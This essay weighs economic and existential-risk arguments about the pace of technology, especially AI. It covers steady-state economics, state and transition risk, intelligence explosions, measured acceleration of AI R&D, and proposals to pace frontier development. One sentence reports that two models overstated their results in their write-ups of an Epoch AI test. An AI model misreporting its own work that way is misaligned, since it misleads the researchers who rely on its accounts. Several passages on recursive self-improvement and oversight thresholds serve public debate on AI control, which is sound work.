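The American economist Herman Daly made the best-known case for ending growth. Daly (1974), in *The Economics of the Steady State*, describes an economy with a constant population and a constant stock of goods such as houses, machines and furniture. Maintaining them takes a flow of materials and energy, which Daly calls throughput. It begins with mining and ends as waste. Daly counts throughput as a cost, because people benefit from having a table, not from wearing it out. Progress means getting more benefit from each unit of throughput:

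service ÷ throughput = (service ÷ stock) × (stock ÷ throughput)

Suppose a town has 1,000 cars that last ten years each, so it buys 100 a year. If engineers make cars that last twenty years, it buys only 50. If neighbours also share cars, so that each car makes twice as many trips a year, the town gets four times as many trips from each car it buys. These changes require new techniques or habits, and Daly wrote that a steady state does not imply "static technology". Kurt Cobb, in *The biggest obstacle to progress is our idea of progress* (Resilience, 2019), writes that people who worked less would have more time for the arts and for one another.

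Daly proposed that governments auction a limited number of permits to extract resources. This would raise resource prices, making it profitable to invent ways of saving materials. He also wanted limits on income and wealth, because growth could no longer be the answer to poverty. Another of his proposals was tradable licences for having children. Births have since fallen without licences, but a steady state also rules out a shrinking population.

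A steady-state economy would be a deliberate arrangement, unlike a recession. Daly (2008) writes in *A Steady-State Economy* that a failed growth economy and a steady-state economy "are not the same thing".

Daly explained why his plan would still need invention. People mine the best ores first, so throughput must eventually rise even if the stock of goods stays constant. A tonne of copper takes 100 tonnes of ore if the ore is 1 per cent copper, and 200 tonnes if it is 0.5 per cent. Better recycling and cheap solar power can offset this for a long time, but only if people keep improving them. Daly accepted that the economy would one day "die of old age". The runaway claim therefore does not apply to a steady state, but the upkeep claim does. A steady state may also produce too little invention for its own upkeep, because firms pay for research partly in the hope of winning growing markets.

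### The case against standing still

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund focused on AI, argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that stopping technological development is not safe once any risky technology exists. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

Their argument starts from state risk, which accumulates with time spent in a dangerous condition, such as a world with large nuclear arsenals. Suppose this risk is 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of surviving a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, or 90.5 per cent, so the total risk is 9.5 per cent. If people get through the dangerous period in 50 years, the total risk is 4.9 per cent. If they never get through it, the total risk reaches 63 per cent after a thousand years and keeps rising towards 100 per cent. Aschenbrenner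 had earlier written in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, that a society that stopped would "stagnate at this high level of risk".

Moving through a dangerous period faster helps only if the period after it is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two reasons to expect this. Further progress brings protective technology, such as better vaccines and earlier detection of new diseases, and richer people pay more for safety because an extra purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. Risk may therefore follow a Kuznets curve, rising while a society gets rich and falling once it is rich enough to prioritize safety, as air pollution has in many countries.

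An earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), puts illustrative numbers on this. In its example, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The yearly risk of a catastrophe of civilisation's own making is about 0.1 per cent today, peaks at nearly 0.2 per cent in about 25 years and then declines, leaving a 65 per cent chance that one never happens. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips just ten years of low risk.

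After the peak, the yearly risk declines slowly. In the long run, each doubling of technology cuts it by only 13 per cent, so halving it takes five doublings, or about 170 years. Over that time, the share of possible consumption that people still enjoy falls to an eighth of what it was, though they end up four times as rich as before.

With the same numbers, a society that stopped all technical change today would continue to face a risk of catastrophe of about 0.1 per cent a year. Its total risk would be lower than the growing society's for roughly 270 years, because it would never reach the peak, but higher after that. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a forum discussion, raises the objection that stagnation might be better if the peak ahead is very high. That is right for anyone concerned with the next few centuries, but a permanent stop still ends in catastrophe if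 the risk never falls.

A safer path than either would be to hold consumption flat, continue to invent, and spend every gain on safety. In the 2024 model, the yearly risk would then halve every 35 years, and the total chance of catastrophe from today would be about 5 per cent instead of 35 per cent. The model's planner rejects this path because they discount the future by 2 per cent a year. Daly's steady state also combines flat consumption with continuing invention, though Daly would want the safety spending to use few materials.

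None of this requires technological progress to accelerate. In the model, the percentage growth rate can fall towards zero, as long as technology improves at least 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubles. But keeping that up may take more and more researchers. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate, a constant research effort would improve technology only about 1.2-fold in each of those periods. On those figures, a society could safely stop accelerating its technology only if it kept increasing its research.

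The model also depends on assumptions that critics dispute. According to a summary of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treated consumption as the source of risk, although the most worrying risks probably come from technology. The 2024 version lets technology raise the risk, but it still assumes that people can always buy enough safety by giving up consumption. If spending cannot reduce some dangers, being richer does not help protect people from them.

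### When speed itself is the danger

Transition risk comes from the change itself, such as an experiment that goes wrong or a new technique that nobody yet understands. The economist Li Gan separates the two risks in a study of AI, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state risk. It leaves transition risk unchanged if each advance is equally dangerous at any speed, and a pause removes transition risk only until the advances resume.

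But an advance may be more dangerous when people rush it. Suppose a society has to pass through a dangerous period that takes 100 years at the normal speed, with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or 9.5 per cent in total. The table shows what happens if the society goes twice as fast.

| Effect of doubling the speed | Yearly risk | Total risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk stays the same | 0.1% | 4.9% |
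| Yearly risk rises by 41% | 0.14% | 6.8% |
| Yearly risk doubles | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Yearly risk quadruples | 0.4% | 18% |

Doubling the pace of invention leaves the yearly risk unchanged if the danger comes from weapons that already exist. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, the yearly risk doubles because people carry out twice as many experiments a year, but the total risk from a given number of experiments is the same at either speed. The yearly risk could quadruple if new techniques interact, or if they arrive faster than regulators can learn about them.

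Most societies face risk both from the technology they already have and from further change, so the safest speed lies somewhere between stopping and going as fast as possible. Suppose existing weapons add a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and change adds 0.4 per cent multiplied by the square of its speed, where today's speed is 1. Over the amount of progress that would take a century at today's speed, the total risk is 39 per cent at today's speed, 33 per cent at half speed and 39 per cent at a quarter. At zero speed, catastrophe is eventually certain. If the 0.4 per cent were only 0.025 per cent, the safest speed would be twice today's.

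2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, infers that slowing down usually makes a catastrophe more likely. It quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion that "as long as there is any state risk at all", meaning any danger in staying at the current level of technology, the safest rate of growth "remains positive". The inference does not follow, because a positive rate can be far below the present one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the safest rate "may easily be high", but this depends on how large state risk and the risk from developing new technology are, and nobody has measured either.

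The 2024 version also lists exceptions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their argument is not a case against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They accept that speeding up could raise or lower transition risk. They also assume that all technologies speed up together and that policy responds well. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace however fast technology advances, so speeding up technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

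### Does faster progress change the very long run?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2014 that general progress does little for the distant future, although he thinks it does enormous good for people alive now and for the next few generations. In his view, material progress has to stop eventually. He cites a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that even 1 per cent of today's growth rate, kept up for 1 per cent of the sun's remaining life, would make each atom in the galaxy worth about 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as modern society. Our distant descendants will therefore live after progress has ended, whether it ended early or late. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with that of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but the same events would have followed a hundred years sooner.

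Faster progress could still matter if it made people better able to survive. But Christiano argues that people create nearly all the threats that could permanently change human affairs, so progress brings the problems closer about as fast as the solutions. He thinks it matters much more which kinds of progress come first, and that work that helps people foresee or solve problems should stay ahead of work that creates them. He calls this differential progress.

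Asteroids and supervolcanoes are exceptions, because they can strike whether or not technology advances. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the probability of human extinction from natural catastrophes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01 per cent a century. Such a low risk gives little reason to hurry, which supports Christiano's view.

He disagrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly about existing dangers. In 2014 he judged that, apart from climate change and a particularly bad nuclear war, people could barely do permanent damage with the technology they had. If so, little state risk builds up while they wait. But if the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, arriving a century sooner avoids a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is not a small effect on the long run. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also thought the state risks of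 waiting were low compared with the risk of the step to advanced AI.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows how the value of faster progress can depend on what ends civilisation. Suppose quality of life is 1 this year and rises by 1 each year until humanity dies out after five years. The total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. If people skip ahead by a year and an asteroid still strikes on the same date, the total is 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20. If an invention causes the end, the end also comes a year early, and the total is 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14. Ord does not say which ending is more likely. He adds that his argument does not directly undermine the view that progress is better than stasis, because it compares faster progress with slower progress, not with none.

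### The safe stasis fallacy

David Manheim, in *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, criticises the assumption that if technology stays the same, society will too. His example, taken from the writer Lewis Anslow, is the movement against nuclear power. Its supporters did not want more coal, but demand for electricity kept growing, so delays to nuclear power meant that more coal was burned. Similarly, ending AI research would not stop people from using existing systems to spread disinformation or automate jobs.

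The fallacy is about what stopping achieves, and Manheim agrees that it does not show going faster is better. He describes a choice between two sets of risks, and thinks people who recognise the dangers of stasis can still disagree about whether to speed up, favour safer technologies or shut everything down.

Nuclear power also shows that restricting one technology need not halt the rest. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulating nuclear power probably slowed American growth over 45 years, but that other industries kept innovating and nothing catastrophic happened. Even so, the air was dirtier than it would have been without the regulation.

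### Who would have to agree?

Daly's permits could work in one country for harms that stay there, such as polluted rivers. But if one country leaves its oil in the ground, others can sell more of theirs. Daly also recognised that growth is "the basis of national power and prestige", so a country that stopped alone might worry about rivals that kept growing. His plan needs most large economies to take part, as does the planet-wide choice of stability that Wong and Bartlett call homeostatic awakening.

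Manheim's coal example shows what happens when people block one technology without reducing demand. A ban works better if it also covers the substitutes or if people want less of the service. But a ban that covers everyone needs enforcement, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose, quoted in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, fears that a global government strong enough to enforce a long ban on AI would make permanent tyranny more likely.

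Part of Christiano's proposal requires less agreement. A single country or charity can pay for better disease detection without anyone's permission, and everyone benefits. Holding back a dangerous technology requires wider agreement, because one country that keeps developing it can undo the restraint of all the others. Differential progress is therefore easier to achieve by speeding up protective technologies than by slowing down dangerous ones.

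Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the most cooperation, since their planner weighs the cost of safety against the benefit to the whole world. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats their result on the condition that nothing, such as "lack of coordination", prevents people from acting. In practice, a government pays the full cost of its own restraint while most of the benefit goes to foreigners. If a measure costs a country $1 billion and brings the world $10 billion in benefits, a country with 5 per cent of the world's people gains $0.5 billion and has no selfish reason to adopt it.

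The 2024 model allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. If the world consisted of ten equal blocs, each caring only about its own citizens, they would start to sacrifice consumption for safety about 75 years later than a single planner would. The yearly risk would by then be about 0.8 per cent, compared with nearly 0.2 per cent when the planner would start. The chance of long-term survival would fall from 65 per cent to roughly 10 per cent. Faster growth would still help, but a ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

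## What does the argument imply for speeding up AI?

People draw opposite conclusions about AI from the treadmill critique. If new problems keep arriving and human researchers find each solution harder than the last, AI that can invent looks like the way to keep up. But if inventions cause many of the problems, AI that invents faster may also create problems faster.

### The case for going faster

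Hornigold's line that "we're all accelerationists now" follows from the premises. A society that cannot stop and needs ever more invention will want any help it can get. The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reaches the same conclusion more optimistically in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology is left because rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says that slowing it down causes deaths it would have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

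Andreessen's evidence is a list of problems and the inventions that solved them, such as the green revolution for starvation and air conditioning for heat. A critic of technology could use the same list, since the new wheat needed far more fertiliser and air conditioning needs a lot of electricity. Andreessen accepts that technology causes problems but assumes that more technology will always solve them.

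One of his own goals would create a problem that technology could hardly fix. He wants to raise everyone to the rich world's level of energy use and then multiply that by 1,000, starting with nuclear power. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. A thousand times as much would release about 40 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, about ten times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Cleaner reactors would not reduce this heat, so people would have to use less energy or use it somewhere other than Earth.

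Jason Willems worries more about a slowdown than about runaway progress. In *Beyond the Plateau* (2025), he argues that humanity has survived by accelerating faster than its problems. Fertiliser and sanitation, for example, arrived as a growing population strained food supplies and urban health. But he thinks many technologies are now close to limits set by physics, and that progress in others depends on power grids and chip factories that take years to build. He considers a plateau inevitable but still wants people to accelerate as much as possible.

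If physics sets the height of the plateau, faster progress only means reaching it sooner. People alive now would benefit from earlier treatments, but the plateau would be no higher. Willems also points out that some discoveries would change little in practice. His example in 2025 was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, because engineers already build systems that assume it is true. A proof came in November 2026 with the help of AI, so AI can evidently answer some of the hardest questions in mathematics without doing much about hunger or disease.

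A better argument for AI comes from the estimates by Bloom and colleagues, which imply that research effort must double about every 14 years to keep growth steady. A population that is about to stop growing cannot keep doubling its research effort for long. If AI could do the research, companies could increase the effort by running more copies of it on more computers. The same estimates imply that increasing research effort by 20 per cent a year would support growth of nearly 6 per cent a year.

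However, this argument does not require AI to keep improving. If today's models could do a researcher's whole job, running more copies would be enough to double research effort every 14 years. If they cannot, society may need better models, but only until they can do that job.

Some opponents of a pause in AI development argue that AI will soon do most of the world's inventing, so a pause would stop progress in general. This is a good reason not to switch off existing models, but a weaker reason not to delay stronger ones, because most companies and hospitals have hardly begun to use the models they can already buy. Delaying stronger models would hold back the invention of new AI while innovation with existing models continued.

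### The case for going slower

In his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that people can never "separate the lions from the lambs". He concluded that "for progress there is no cure", and that safety could come only from a long series of small, correct decisions.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on neural networks, applies this to AI. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he argues that greater understanding gives small groups more power to do good and harm. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a few people could use to cause a catastrophe, such as a deadly pandemic. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but he expects people to discover one eventually if research continues under present institutions. He thinks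 an AI far more capable than humans would make that happen much sooner.

Nielsen adds that an obedient AI could be as dangerous as a rebellious one, because it would do what a dictator or a doomsday cult asked. He accepts that people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems technology has caused so far, and says he would probably leave the worry to later generations if such an AI were not on the way. His argument therefore fits the long fall in deaths from famine and disease, but he thinks the future may differ from that record because problems may arrive faster.

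Institutions are unlikely to speed up as much as AI does. Courts and regulators learn from repeated experience of situations that stay roughly the same. If a regulator takes five years to write a rule and the technology changes every ten years, the rule is useful for the other five. If the technology changes every year, the rule is out of date before it takes effect. AI can help officials read evidence and draft rules, but elections, court cases and treaties depend on people who need time to make up their minds.

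In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace the problem of alignment, or making AI act as people intend, to the economy as well as the technology. They argue that companies competing for profit and speed will not build AI that serves human well-being, however good the engineering. They criticise accelerationists for relying on free markets alone to guide technology and neglecting social innovation. If AI did cause explosive growth, O'Neill and colleagues expect the extra production to use more resources than greater efficiency saves, as in Jevons's case of coal. They propose capping resource use to prevent this rebound.

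They also claim that developing human-level AI in a growing economy would train it to pursue exponential growth as a goal. This does not follow, because companies train models on tasks such as writing code, and a model need not adopt its owner's goals. Their point about competition is stronger. A company that spends longer on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to be careful.

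Supporters of a steady-state economy, like the one Daly proposed, have started to make AI part of their case. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Rollo calls the risk from AI "the apex of growth mania". Rollo sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which he says was the first city to adopt a resolution calling for a moratorium on AI that matches humans at every mental task.

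### What decides between them

The answer depends on whether AI increases the supply of solutions, and the speed at which people adopt them, more than it increases the supply of problems. Suppose a society solves 100 units of problem a year and creates 90 new ones, so the follow-on ratio, k, is 0.9. The table shows four possibilities.

| Effect of AI | Solved per year | Created per year | Change in the backlog | k |
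|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | −10 | 0.9 |
| Doubles both | 200 | 180 | −20 | 0.9 |
| Doubles problems, adds 20% to solutions | 120 | 180 | +60 | 1.5 |
| Doubles solutions, adds 20% to problems | 200 | 108 | −92 | 0.54 |

If AI speeds up everything equally, the backlog clears faster when k was already below 1 and grows faster when k was above 1. So people who agree that AI will double the pace of everything can still disagree about whether to welcome it, because they disagree about k.

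AI probably won't speed up everything equally. A solution usually works only when many people use it. A vaccine, for example, has to go through trials and then reach millions of people. Some harms also require wide use, as the damage from CFCs did, and slow adoption delays them too. But other harms need only one user. Someone who writes a computer worm or a recipe for a pathogen does not have to persuade a regulator, train a workforce or find customers. Where a single user can do great damage, faster invention is likely to raise k.

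### Is AI speeding up invention?

The best evidence comes from AI research itself. Staff from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

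Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gives 1.4.

METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

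The figure of 80 per cent may also give AI too much credit. Progress in AI software comes from trying ideas, which takes researchers to think of them and computers to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling the labour alone raises the pace by 46 per cent, while doubling both labour and computing doubles it. A company therefore has good reason to buy more computers for its researchers' experiments when AI makes those researchers more productive. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half if the extra computers are counted separately. If that is right, the speed-up will last only as long as companies can keep adding computers.

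Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal measure of capability had been rising at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But a month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a significant factor in the laboratory's recent gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). The October report is better evidence for the period it covers because it rests on measurements, but Google may have sped up since.

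In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a new idea. It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

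These findings fit together if AI now does much of the routine work of research, such as writing code and running tests, but is still poor at the inventive part. An organisation can go much faster with that kind of help. But the models may not yet be able to supply new ideas, which society will run short of according to the treadmill critique.

All of this evidence concerns AI research, where an experiment may take an hour, but medical research is slower. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, with four spent finding the molecule and eight on trials and approval. If AI made the first stage ten times as fast, the whole process would still take 8.4 years, making it only about 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI found the molecule instantly, the process would take eight years. New wheat varieties face a similar limit because they have to grow in real fields for several seasons.

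Some problems persist because people lack good care or access to existing inventions. Naghavi and colleagues forecast that better care and wider access to existing antibiotics would save far more lives than new drugs against the bacteria that are hardest to treat. If an AI invented new antibiotics, clinics would still need money to buy them.

### Electricity and borrowed money

AI needs a great deal of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030, a rise of 530 in six years. Solar generation rose by about 1,400 terawatt-hours in the three years to 2025, so the world as a whole can supply the extra power cleanly, even if the forecast proves too low.

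Data centres cluster in a few places and their owners want power now. Their demand has worsened the shortage of gas turbines, so everyone else who needs a gas power station pays more. This extra cost is an externality of AI.

AI companies are also paying for their computers with money that investors expect to recover through rapid growth. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index of mainly technology shares, fell by 5.5 per cent. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres needs its sales to grow, so it has a strong reason to oppose any slowdown. In Driouich and Kallis's terms, this is a growth dependence and not a growth imperative, because without the growth lenders and shareholders would lose money but the data centres would still be there.

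### Finding flaws and rushing to fix them

AI is now good at finding flaws in software. Each flaw that a defender finds and repairs is one fewer for an attacker to exploit. But organisations have to install the repairs, known as patches, and a patch can break something else.

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a string of failures hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that neither the government nor the companies had evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

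Organisations are hurrying to patch flaws that AI has found, and hurried patches can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. One outage is not enough to show that AI has made computer systems less reliable overall, but it shows how solving one problem can cause another.

Suppose a company installs 100 patches a year and one in a hundred breaks something, so it can expect one failure a year. If AI finds ten times as many flaws, the company has 1,000 patches to install and can expect ten failures. If it also cuts its testing short and one patch in fifty breaks something, it can expect twenty. Whether k is above 1 depends on how the damage from these failures compares with the damage attackers would have done through the 1,000 flaws. Nobody has published such a comparison, but a single serious attack can do more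 damage than many brief outages.

This burden may also be temporary. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, so the rush should pass once AI has found most of them. But it will continue if people keep adding new code, much of which AI now writes, with as many flaws as before. Programmers could prevent that by using AI to find and fix flaws before they release the code, so users wouldn't need patches for them.

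### Could the loop run away?

Some people expect AI to improve itself so quickly that no human measure of pace will apply. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the mathematics of this idea. The starting point is the equation that economists use for research, dA/dt = α × S × A^φ, in which φ sets how far past ideas help or hinder new ones. Now let AI do all the research, and let A stand for how much research it does per unit of computing power. Research effort, S, is then the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by A, which gives:

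dA/dt = α × C × A^(1+φ)

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in A speeds up only if φ is above 1. With AI researchers, it speeds up if φ is above 0, even if computing power stays constant, and heads towards a finite-time singularity like the one in the equation for cities. Bloom and colleagues found a φ of 0.8 for computer chips, which would lead to a singularity, and −2.4 for the whole American economy, which would make growth keep slowing down. Nobody knows which value is closer for AI research.

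Ord objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas each AI system takes some time, which he calls the generation time, to build the next. A finite number of generations can bring only a finite improvement, however large the improvement in each. To reach a singularity, AI would have to pass through infinitely many generations in a limited time, which is possible only if generation times shorten quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Wong and Bartlett's deadlines for civilisations likewise add up to a fixed end date only if they shorten quickly enough.

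The table shows what happens if the first generation takes two years.

| How generation time changes | Time for 10 generations | Time for 100 | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | After 4 years |
| 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on | 5.9 years | 10.4 years | Never |
| Halves until it reaches 3 months | 5.3 years | 28 years | Never |
| Stays at 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | Never |

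In the second row the generations shrink towards zero, but not fast enough to produce a singularity. In the third row they stop shrinking at three months. Ord thinks generations very likely have some minimum length like this. Engineers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades.

Any fixed delay in the loop therefore rules out a singularity, including a delay people impose, such as a required month of testing before each model helps build the next. Progress can still be fast. If A doubles with every three-month generation, it grows 16-fold each year. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, leaving little time for safety research or public debate.

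Whether slow human steps make people safer depends on whether AI companies have to wait for those steps. If companies can keep developing AI while legislators spend years agreeing on a law, the delay doesn't slow AI and only puts legislators further behind.

Ord's result also matters to the accelerationists. In West's account of cities and Pueyo's account of energy, the need for invention becomes infinite at a fixed date. If the supply of invention cannot become infinite too, no amount of acceleration would meet that need, and people would have to reduce it, for instance by letting population or energy use level off.

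It is hard to tell in advance which path AI is on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will run away. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept rising by the same step, progress would outpace exponential growth but never reach a singularity. The futurist Ramez Naam, who predicted the fall in the cost of solar power early, is sceptical of self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Ord suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop is getting shorter.

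### Protective inventions first

One option between accelerating everything and stopping is to speed up some inventions more than others. Christiano recommended this approach, called differential progress, and the goal is the bottom row of the table on solutions and problems.

The order in which inventions arrive can matter as much as their number. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, whose effect depends heavily on whether it comes before or after many countries have long-range missiles. A company that builds an AI model good at finding security flaws can let the makers of widely used software try it first, so they can repair their products before attackers get similar tools. Medical researchers can work on detecting new diseases before anyone makes it easier to design a pathogen.

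This works best for problems that people can foresee. It also requires that protective uses can be separated from dangerous ones, which von Neumann thought was seldom possible. A model that finds flaws for a defender finds the same flaws for an attacker, so the defender's advantage is a head start of some months, which is wasted if installing the patches takes longer. Ord fears that self-improving AI would tend to favour the dangerous side, since it would speed up AI's abilities more than the research and public discussion that make them safe.

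O'Neill and colleagues would instead distinguish between kinds of AI, preferring systems that people use as tools to ones that act by themselves. Specialised tools can do a great deal of good. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists around the world without acting by itself. But companies want general systems because one product can do many jobs, so a voluntary preference for narrow tools is unlikely to last.

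### Proposals to pace the frontier

In 2026 several heads of AI companies called for slower AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and in November he proposed a law to achieve it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and it would allow governments to block risky training. It would also require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

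In Ord's terms, this wait sets a minimum generation time, and it slows progress by a larger fraction as AI speeds up. A 90-day wait lengthens a six-month generation to nine months, which cuts the pace by a third. If AI shortens the work to one month, the same wait makes the generation four months long and cuts the pace by three-quarters. The wait would not limit how much better each generation is, so a company might respond by improving each generation more.

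Tadepalli instead favours restricting the computing power that companies use for research, because it contributes so much to the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the likely outcome of rapid self-improvement is so bad that people should consider stopping the laboratories, and notes that the laboratories could also choose to stop.

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Expensive rules do favour companies that can afford them, but they can also reduce risk. The objection is therefore a better reason to exempt small developers, whose models are less likely to be dangerous, than to have no rules. A bigger weakness of such rules is that a law in one country does not slow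 developers elsewhere.

Any rule tied to the speed of progress also needs someone to measure that speed honestly. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In August the company said in a public report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, by METR's calculation. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Early in November the company wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress, and Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had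 already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web, they suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, because that can make a model more capable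 without making it better at predicting text.
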